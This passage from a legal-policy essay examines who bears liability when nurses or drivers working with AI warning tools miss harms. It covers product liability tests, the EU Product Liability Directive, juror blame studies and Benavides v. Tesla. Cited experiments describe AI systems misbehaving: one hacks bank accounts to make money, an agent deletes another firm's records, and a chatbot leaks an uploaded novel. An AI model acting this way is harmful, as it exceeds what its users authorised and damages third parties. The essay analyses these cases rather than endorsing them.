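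The risk-utility test compares the tool with a better tool, so the tool can fail the test even though it halves the number of missed emergencies. Suppose the software gives every patient a risk score and flags those above a threshold. Another version could also list the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged patients, 1,910 people, for a nurse to check closely. Patients the tool misses often score just below the threshold, so suppose the list includes 60 of the 100 emergencies the tool misses. If nurses catch 90% of those 60 and still catch half of the other 40, they miss 26 patients instead of 50. At ten minutes per patient, the checks take about 320 hours, or about 13 hours for each of the 24 lives saved.

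A court that believed these figures would probably call the original design defective, but the family has to prove them. Only one patient in 32 on the list has an emergency, so nurses might soon ignore the list as they ignore false alarms. No one has yet tested the alternative design in a trial. Peck predicts that courts will soon stop requiring proof of a reasonable alternative design, which would help this family a great deal.

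The families could also fail on causation. The list would have saved 24 of the 50 patients who died, so each family has a 48% chance that the defect caused the death, and it needs more than 50%. The tool's records could help some families by showing which patients had scores high enough for the list. Nurses missed 30 of those 60 patients and would have missed only 6 with the list, so each of those 30 families has an 80% chance that the defect caused the death. The other 20 families have no claim, because their relatives scored too low for the list.

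The developer might reply that the nurses misused the tool by taking its silence to mean that nothing was wrong. That is a weak defence if the misuse was foreseeable. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a Chevrolet Corvair's steering mechanism into the driver's head. General Motors argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. The court held that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. It did not have to make the car foolproof. Relying too much on an alarm is at least as foreseeable as a collision.

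The consumer-expectation test is hard to apply here because the hospital and the patient expect different things. The hospital knew that the tool misses one emergency in ten, while the patient may know only that a computer is monitoring him. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes an old complaint that the test does little for safety when a danger is obvious, because buyers expect the danger whether or not there is a good reason for it.

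Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries about the opposite mistake, which is imposing too much liability. American law often treats a departure from what the manufacturer intended as a malfunction. A manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate under particular physical conditions, so an airbag that meets its specification has not malfunctioned even if the passenger is hurt. AI developers tend to write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from that intention, and the developer is strictly liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

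On the ward, a tool whose stated goal was to flag every emergency would malfunction in 100 of 1,000 emergencies, but the same tool would never malfunction if its stated goal were 90%. Who pays shouldn't depend on how someone worded the specification. Geistfeld would compare the tool's performance with what consumers expect after an adequate warning that some risk remains. This is a sensible way to avoid making developers liable for every miss, but it leaves the 50 families without compensation if the developer published its miss rate.

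### Warnings and the learned intermediary

A product can also be defective because its maker did not adequately warn of a risk. The developer of the ward's tool disclosed that the tool misses one emergency in ten, but not that nurses who rely on it catch only half of those misses, because the developer had never measured this. Warning the nurses would probably have achieved little, because instructions work poorly against automation bias. The hospital could have made more use of the warning, since its managers can change staffing or buy a different tool.

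Patients would not have seen either warning. Under the learned-intermediary rule, which most American states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty by warning the clinician instead of the patient. The clinician knows the patient and can weigh the risk for them. Courts developed the rule mainly for drugs and doctors, and it is unclear how far it covers software that nurses use.

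The rule assumes that the clinician's judgment is independent of the product. That is reasonable for a drug, which does not affect the doctor who prescribes it, but the Ohio State experiment showed that a warning tool does affect the nurse's judgment. A court that accepted such evidence would have good reason not to treat the nurse as a safeguard against the tool's errors.

### The hospital's own duties

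A hospital can be negligent in how it organises care even if every nurse was careful. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player broke his leg, and surgeons later amputated part of it because the plaster cast had cut off its circulation. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that a jury could find the hospital negligent, partly because it had too few trained nurses at the bedside who could recognise what was happening to the leg.

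A family on the ward could argue that the hospital should have measured the tool's effect on its nurses, which would have taken little effort. Staff could review each emergency that the tool did not flag and record whether a nurse caught it. After 20 such emergencies, they would expect to find that nurses had missed ten, where two used to be normal. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 times.

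The twentieth unflagged emergency comes after about 4,000 patients, a fifth of the total. By then, 8 of the 40 deaths caused by the pairing have occurred. The other 32 occur after a careful hospital would have known about the problem. The hospital's liability for those 32 depends on whether it could then have done something worthwhile, such as asking the developer for the list or assigning one nurse to unflagged patients. The sceptic's view is therefore more convincing for a tool that a hospital has used for years than for a new one.

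### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so the developer of an AI tool is a manufacturer. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data that they use only for work. A firm whose coding agent deletes its production database therefore has no claim under the directive.

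Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

A warning tool has that purpose. The family could argue that it failed when it gave no warning, and that its developer could foresee how nurses would use it. They could also cite the EU Court of Justice's 2015 ruling that patients may expect an especially high level of safety from pacemakers. The developer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect a tool that catches everything, and that this one made the ward much safer.

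I would expect most judges to be reluctant to treat every miss as a defect.

If they did, all 50 families would win, including the ten whose relatives the old ward would also have missed, because a flag would have saved all 50 patients.

Several of the Directive's rules make claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

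These rules help people who can't find out what went wrong inside a machine. On the ward everyone knows what went wrong, and the dispute is about whether it counts as a defect. Two other provisions matter more for human-AI teams:

- A developer can't pay less because someone else, such as a nurse, also contributed to the harm. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the payment.
- A developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak here, because researchers have written about over-reliance since the 1980s.

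A hospital that only uses the tool is not liable under the Directive, but one that builds its own tool or substantially modifies someone else's counts as a manufacturer.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

Each EU country must pass a law to put the Directive into effect by 9 December 2026, and many are late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that on 4 December Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive does not normally give patients rights against a private company until national law does, so patients in late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

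National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, and that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption that applies when a claim is excessively difficult to prove.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Recent incidents with AI agents did much to renew the debate (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

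The withdrawn proposal would have done little for the ward's families. It would have helped claimants prove that a defendant's fault caused the harm, but they would still have had to prove the fault itself. Its preamble also excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice that a person then took into account, which is how most human-AI teams in hospitals work.

### Three American approaches

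*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and agents. Its central argument is that these models bring large benefits that their developers are never paid for. Strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm, though they earn only part of the benefit, so they would hold back useful features. For example, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse too many reasonable questions.

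The government could subsidise developers for the benefits they provide to others, but Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not change a developer's incentive to block each particular risky answer. This argument is persuasive for chatbots, which respond to an enormous variety of requests, but less so for the ward's tool, which does one job for a hospital that can pay for it.

Ramakrishnan also considers a chatbot that helps doctors diagnose patients. If it makes up plainly false information, he thinks it may be right for the developer to pay without proof of fault. If it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies, he would require proof of fault. If neither the developer nor the doctor was at fault, the death is an interaction harm, and the patient's family gets nothing. Ramakrishnan says he is mostly concerned with preventing harm and preserving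 benefits, rather than with justice between the two parties, so his argument leaves open whether someone else should compensate the family.

He does want to make negligence easier to prove. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would cover a chatbot that encouraged a child to commit suicide, but probably not a warning tool that missed one emergency in ten, the rate its developer had stated.

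Ramakrishnan is more doubtful about product liability. No state court had clearly decided whether software is a product, and he objects that product liability focuses on the finished product instead of the procedures behind it. That objection matters for human-AI teams because the ward family's best complaint, that nobody tested the nurses and the tool together, is about a procedure.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, are more optimistic about existing law. They argue that the "black box" problem matters less than many scholars think, because courts can judge whether a defendant acted reasonably or a design was defective without knowing how the AI reached its decision. They think it is harder to choose between one rule for all AI and different rules for different uses. They favour the latter, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation.

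That flexibility makes sense, since a chatbot that defames someone has little in common with a car that hits someone. But two rules can apply to one accident involving a human-AI team. If a court judges the nurse under negligence and the tool under product liability, both can pass, and then neither the nurse nor the tool's maker is liable for the patient's death.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, is working on principles for such cases, with Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan writing the drafts. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute chose to write principles because courts had not decided enough AI cases for it to restate the law. The project began in October 2024 and was still in development in May 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability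 Comes Into Focus* (2026). The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists a 30 October 2026 meeting on a preliminary draft. A final text is therefore probably some way off, and it would not bind any court.

### Making a joint test part of reasonable care

If most developers tested people and tools together, a court would readily find a developer who skipped the test negligent. But a court could find negligence even if few developers ran the test. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held those owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

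For a widely used tool, a joint trial easily passes the Hand test. Suppose a trial costs $2 million, and hospitals with the tool see 10,000 emergencies a year. An improvement as good as the list would save 240 lives a year. If the trial has a one-in-ten chance of leading to such an improvement, it would save 24 lives on average in the first year, at about $83,000 each. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The sceptic is right that a developer who skips this trial is at fault.

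The families may still get nothing, even though the developer was negligent, because they have to show that a joint trial would probably have led to an improvement and that the improvement would probably have saved their relative. If the chance of an improvement was only one in ten, they fail at the first step. A legislature could solve this by making joint trials compulsory and presuming that a developer who skipped one had caused the harm.

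Compulsory trials would also deal with the problem, identified by Ramakrishnan, that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating risks. A developer that expects to be sued may prefer not to know that nurses' checking has fallen by almost half, because a trial showing this would be the best evidence against it in court. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

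Some existing rules partly fill the gap. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors people must catch. A developer might try to comply by putting a notice on the screen, which would probably change little.

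Article 14 could matter more when combined with the new Product Liability Directive. If a court decided that effective oversight requires evidence from real users, a developer without such evidence would have broken a mandatory safety rule, and the court could presume that its product was defective. This will take time, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review.

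The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recommends that regulators require driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 automation. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and repeat its warnings often enough to keep the driver's eyes on the road. The agency also wants federal guidelines to limit the speed of automated driving to what the whole system can handle, and it wants cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash.

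These recommendations treat the driver and the car as a team, unlike a braking test on an empty track, but they still cover equipment and warnings rather than results. A driver can look at the road and fail to notice that the car ahead has stopped. A full team standard would put ordinary drivers in the car, let them get used to the automation, and measure how often they avoid a stationary vehicle. Progress is also slow. The NTSB asked for performance standards for driver monitoring in 2020 and still called the need urgent six years later.

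### Harms that a tested team would still cause

Suppose regulators required the ward's team to catch 97% of emergencies, and the developer added the list. The team would catch 97.4% and pass, but it would still miss 26 patients in every 1,000 emergencies. Nurses without the tool would have caught 16 of them. If nobody knows of a better design, those 16 deaths are interaction harms, down from 40.

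A test can also miss people whom the tool puts at greater risk. One emergency in 20 on the ward might involve a patient whose heart medicine hides the warning signs from the tool. A trial with 2,000 patients would include about five such emergencies, and the team would miss two or three, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. Similarly, if one driver in 250 needs more than seven seconds to take over, a test with 100 takeovers has a two-in-three chance of including no takeover that slow. Larger trials would reveal more of these problems, but at some point another trial costs more than the harm it would prevent.

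Teams also change after the test. Nurses who checked carefully during a three-month trial may become less careful in the second year, and the developer may update the software. Regular reviews like the one described for the hospital would detect large changes, but only after some patients had died.

Passing a good test would also be strong evidence that the developer and the hospital had taken reasonable care. The families of the remaining 16 patients would then find it even harder to win a negligence claim than the families of the original 40.

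## Whom do jurors and courts blame in practice?

In theory, the families of the 40 patients lose because nobody fell below a standard of care. A jury might disagree, because jurors hear about one death and not the thousand emergencies around it. Once jurors find that anyone was careless, most American states have them divide the fault in percentages, which determine how much the injured person gets and from whom.

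### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if that operator had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the force. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary of the idea that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

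Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. At Three Mile Island, a panel light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, when the light showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. Much of the early criticism still fell on the operators. After flight 447 crashed, press coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had abruptly left them to fly by hand. Elish sees a longer pattern in aviation, where automation increasingly took over the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

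These cases show that the pattern exists, but Elish picked them, so they can't show how common it is. The courts also did not always follow it. A French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over flight 447, and three of the four people convicted over the Überlingen collision were managers. In both cases, though, the operators closest to the accident had died before the verdict, so the courts could not have punished them.

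### Who gets the blame when a person and a machine share a task?

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 786 Americans. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver failed to steer away from a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Participants rated, on scales up to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the pedestrian's death. The table shows the combined averages.

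| Main driver and backup | Main driver's blame | Backup's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 74 | 74 |
| Human, machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine, machine | 68 | 69 |

The person gets more blame than the machine, whichever of them was the main driver. But human drivers got about as much blame with a machine partner as with a human one, while the machine's blame fell by 11 to 15 points when it shared the car with a person. This differs slightly from a crumple zone, because much of the blame removed from the machine was not reassigned to anyone.

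In a second story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup heavily whether it was a machine (84) or a person (87). Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too easy on carmakers when both drivers err, and that regulators may need to set safety rules instead.

Both drivers in the first story made a mistake, so it doesn't describe an interaction harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It reports four experiments, with about 1,800 participants, in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful error with a loan and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did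 this even when they imagined being the human themselves. The best-supported explanation was that they saw the AI as having less freedom to choose its actions.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts to do so. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame. That fits Awad's second story, since only the machine did anything wrong. The crumple zone therefore seems to be a real tendency when the person could have stopped the harm, or when nobody knows what went wrong. A nurse on the ward who missed an unflagged emergency is in that position.

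Doctors can also attract blame by disagreeing with an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rates tended to help the radiologist.

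If real jurors react the same way, a nurse who dismisses a correct flag faces much more legal risk than one who misses a patient the AI didn't flag. That may be fair, since the flag was a warning. But it also gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice they believe is wrong, and wrong advice becomes dangerous when people habitually go along with it.

### How a small share of fault can cost everything

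States differ in how an injured person's own fault affects what she can recover. Suppose she has lost $100,000 and a jury decides that she was 1% at fault. Under comparative negligence, she can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states such as Maryland still use, any fault bars her claim. Many states combine the two rules, reducing the award in proportion to her fault but denying it entirely once her share reaches a threshold of 50% or 51%.

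Other rules apply when there are two or more defendants. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so the victim loses the share of any defendant who can't pay. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, even one whose share is 1%.

Because small changes in percentages can matter so much, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people choose them. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors and taught them a simple version of negligence. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all with a $100,000 loss:

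- A man uses AI to clone an influencer's voice for a fan forum, and a scammer plays one of his recordings to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, plus a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes the records of another business on the same server.

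In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so most often in the cases of the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the company's product had clearly contributed to the loss.

An AI system can't be sued, so in the second phase participants learned that it could bear no fault and divided the total again among the other three parties. In the first phase, three participants had all assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Here is how each of them reassigned the AI's 15%, and what the author would then receive under comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

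| What the juror did | Author | Company | Editor | Award if both can pay | Award if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved fault to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% leaked blame if the benchmark is that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, and 27% did if spreading that fault in proportion counts as neutral.

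The 27% figure better measures whether jurors turn against victims and users, because a juror who keeps everyone's relative shares the same hasn't changed her mind about anybody. Some of that 27% may be ordinary inconsistency between answers to two similar questions. The 73% figure is more relevant to someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee.

Even if a juror spreads the AI's share of fault proportionally among the other parties, a victim near a threshold can lose her claim. Suppose damages are $100,000 and a juror assigns 45% of the fault to the victim and 15% to the AI. Removing the AI raises the victim's share to 53%, so in a state with a 50% bar her award falls from $55,000 to nothing. Under contributory negligence, a victim with no fault keeps the full $100,000 if the juror spreads the AI's share proportionally, but gets nothing if the juror shifts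 even one point to her.

In the third phase, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result as they typed. Some learned a rule with a threshold and others did not. Few answers moved a share across the threshold (10 of 258 among participants told about one, and 3 of 131 among the rest). Taken together, the threshold rules made an outcome favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely, though the true effect could be close to zero.

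Participants who did move a share across the threshold seldom mentioned money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award, and justified this with an assurance about data safety that was not in the story. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier reasons. Real juries may move shares across the threshold more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's finding that juries in states with a 51% bar are less likely to put a victim's share above half, although other differences between states could explain that.

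These cases test how people shift blame, but they provide little evidence about harm without fault because all four contain some careless conduct. The owner of the deleted records, for example, had ignored two emails recommending backups. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100%, so participants who thought everyone had been reasonable could not say so, whereas a real jury can find that nobody was negligent.

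Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim herself. It would matter less on the ward, where the hospital already pays for its nurses' negligence and an unconscious patient is hard to blame.

Operators who are injured themselves are the most exposed. A driver might be hurt because she and her car both reacted too late. If jurors divided fault in line with Awad's blame ratings of 73 for a human backup and 57 for the machine, her share would be 56%, and in many states she would get nothing because her share is over half. Blame ratings aren't verdicts, and the victim in Awad's story was a pedestrian, but an ordinary human bias could plausibly be enough to deny a driver compensation.

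### Hindsight

Jurors also know that harm occurred, and hindsight bias makes an accident seem more predictable after it has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group got the same facts but was told that a flood had occurred, and judged whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Most found the city negligent, and an instruction to guard against hindsight made no real difference.

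Outcome bias, which is slightly different, means judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even if the person judging knows exactly what the odds were. Experts have it too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave anaesthetists descriptions of the same care, ending in either a temporary or a permanent injury. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

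That result is worrying for the ward's nurse, whose defence depends on other nurses testifying that her brief check was reasonable. They would judge the check knowing that a patient had died, whereas she was dealing with 191 unflagged patients, of whom one had an emergency.

However, jurors are not always harsh. In *Doctors and Juries*, Peters (2007) reviewed studies that compared malpractice verdicts with independent opinions of the care. Doctors won 80% to 90% of jury trials when the evidence of negligence was weak, and about half even when it was strong. Either hindsight has less influence in a real courtroom than in an experiment, or something else, such as respect for doctors, outweighs it.

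### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly injured.

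In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

The plaintiffs' case was largely about how the person and the car worked together. They argued that the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't suited to, because the car checked for hands on the wheel instead of watching the driver with a camera, and because it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

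Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the accident, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane would have made cars stop for threats that did not exist, and argues that the plaintiffs are judging a 2019 design with hindsight.

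The hindsight objection is fairly persuasive about the braking, where the trade-off was real and the technology immature, but weak about the other two alleged defects. In 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla and other carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers better, and General Motors was already selling a car that did both. This is compatible with Tesla's point that no 2019 car had *all* the features the plaintiffs wanted.

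Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to show. A driver who presses the accelerator while searching the floor may not respond to another warning. But if Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee would at least have known that he was driving the car himself.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek. The cap would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page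 (2026).

The verdict gives Elish's theory mixed support. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the nearest human but ordered the company to pay $243 million. Hans's research on civil juries, as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, found that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals, and not simply because corporations have more money.

### Fault, or strict liability in disguise?

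Tesla's supporters think the jury made the company pay regardless of fault while claiming to find fault. That is hard to reconcile with the punitive damages, which in Florida require something close to a reckless disregard for life. The jury may have been wrong about that, but it was plainly condemning what Tesla had done. McGee was also careless by any standard, so the crash was not an interaction harm, and the verdict doesn't show how a jury would treat one.

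Defendants do not lose every case in which somebody is badly hurt. If they did, whatever precautions they had taken, that would be a sign that juries in other cases were still applying a strict rule without admitting it. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and Stempel (2026) reports for Reuters that many similar suits were settled or dismissed before trial. Settlements are usually secret, so they may hide a good deal of compensation for harms that nobody could have proved were caused by negligence.

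The company in the earlier example reasonably skips 200 precautions and then has two accidents that cost $20 million each. If hindsight led juries to find negligence every time, the company would pay $40 million, the same as under strict liability. But if juries decided for the victim in 15% of such cases, roughly the rate at which doctors lose when the evidence against them is weak, victims would receive an average of $6 million of the $40 million. Most victims would get nothing, and the few who recovered their full losses would do so through a mistaken finding that someone had been careless.

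## Would enterprise liability cover these harms?

Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the harms its activity typically causes, whether or not it was at fault. Under such a rule, the families on the ward would only have to show that the death was a typical result of running a ward with this tool, not that a nurse had been careless.

Lawyers use "enterprise liability" in two senses. One is the strict liability of a single business for the typical risks of its activities. The other is joint liability, in which a court treats several firms as a common enterprise and lets the victim collect the full loss from any of them. A rule can impose either kind of liability without the other.

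Some versions of enterprise liability also depend on somebody's fault. *Enterprise Liability and Risk Governance in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Bharti and Kaur, 2026) describes a proposal by Lauren Geisser to make Uber pay for crashes its drivers cause, because driving people around is the company's business. The proposal builds on vicarious liability, which normally requires the driver to have been negligent, so that doctrine alone would not help someone injured by a careful driver.

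### Factories and exploding bottles

In the late nineteenth century, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine usually had to prove that his employer was negligent. He could lose the case if he had been careless or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Between 1910 and 1920 most states replaced these lawsuits with workers' compensation. The employer pays for injuries that arise out of the job, regardless of fault, and in exchange the worker gives up the right to sue. Benefits are limited, typically to medical costs and part of the lost wages. Abraham and Rabin (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, call workers' compensation the most far-reaching tort reform ever adopted and see no significant desire to return to the old system.

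Workers' compensation already covers interaction harms inside a workplace. If a careful worker loses a hand while using a sound machine, the employer pays, and nobody has to decide whether the worker or the machine caused the injury. But the system covers only employees, so it would not pay the family of a patient who died in a hospital.

A similar idea appeared in product law in 1944. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, the Supreme Court of California inferred negligence from the explosion and upheld her award. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the manufacturer liable even without negligence. He argued that an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, while a manufacturer can insure against the risk, so that the cost is "distributed among the public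 as a cost of doing business".

In 1963, Traynor's court adopted strict liability for defective products only, and his own rule had the same limit. But his reasoning about insurance applies equally to a tool that works as specified.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued on economic grounds for placing accident costs on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can reduce them at the lowest cost. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff suggested that a court should put the loss on whoever is best placed to weigh the costs and benefits and act on the result, instead of weighing them itself. A judge applying the Hand test has to work out whether a better sensor was worth its price, but under their approach the judge only has to decide whether the developer is best placed to work that out. A developer that has to pay for the deaths has a good reason to do the calculation.

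Gregory Keating defends enterprise liability as fair. In Bharti and Kaur's summary, he thinks that those who profit from an activity should share the cost of its injuries, and that accident rules are fair if everyone can expect to benefit from them before any accident happens, including those who end up worst off. Most patients on the ward can expect to benefit even without compensation, because the tool lowers their risk. But it raises the risk for patients whose heart medicine hides their symptoms from it, so Keating's argument for compensation is strongest for them.

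### Proposals for driverless cars

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, imagines a pedestrian who darts in front of a driverless car. Its engineers programmed it to avoid hitting people, even by steering into a wall, but it brakes gently instead and injures her. Nobody can trace this to a defect. Vladeck wants courts to impose strict liability for such accidents, because carmakers can spread the cost through their prices and both sides save the expense of arguing about fault. He would make the carmaker and its suppliers jointly liable because they worked towards a common end.

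Vladeck's proposal doesn't cover human-AI teams. He sees no need to change the law while people guide a machine or can override it, because he expects that some person or company will then be responsible for any wrongful act. But a person can be closely involved in an accident without having done anything wrong. The proposal may also save less than he hopes, because strict liability would apply only when it was unreasonable to blame a person or a defect, and the parties might have to argue about fault first.

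Abraham and Rabin avoid that argument by not requiring fault. Under their system, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, carmakers would finance a national fund for people injured by highly automated cars. The fund would cover all medical expenses and pay up to $1 million for lost wages, $500,000 for lasting injuries and $1 million for a death. Victims could no longer sue the carmaker over a defect, except for punitive damages where state law allowed them. The system would start once a quarter of registered American vehicles were at Level 4 or 5, at which nobody has to be ready to take over, and that is still a long way off.

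Abraham and Rabin exclude Level 3 cars, which hand control back to a driver, from their enterprise liability proposal. Some Level 3 crashes are caused by the automation, some by a driver taking over badly, and some by both, and they think that sorting them out would be "a game not worth the candle". The proposal therefore doesn't cover the crashes most likely to involve harm from the interaction between driver and automation.

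A fund could instead cover every crash that happens while the automation is on or shortly after it hands over, without sorting them. The car's records would usually show when the handoff took place. American regulators have used a similar window, requiring companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The fund would also cover some crashes that were entirely the driver's fault, but workers' compensation is imprecise in the same way.

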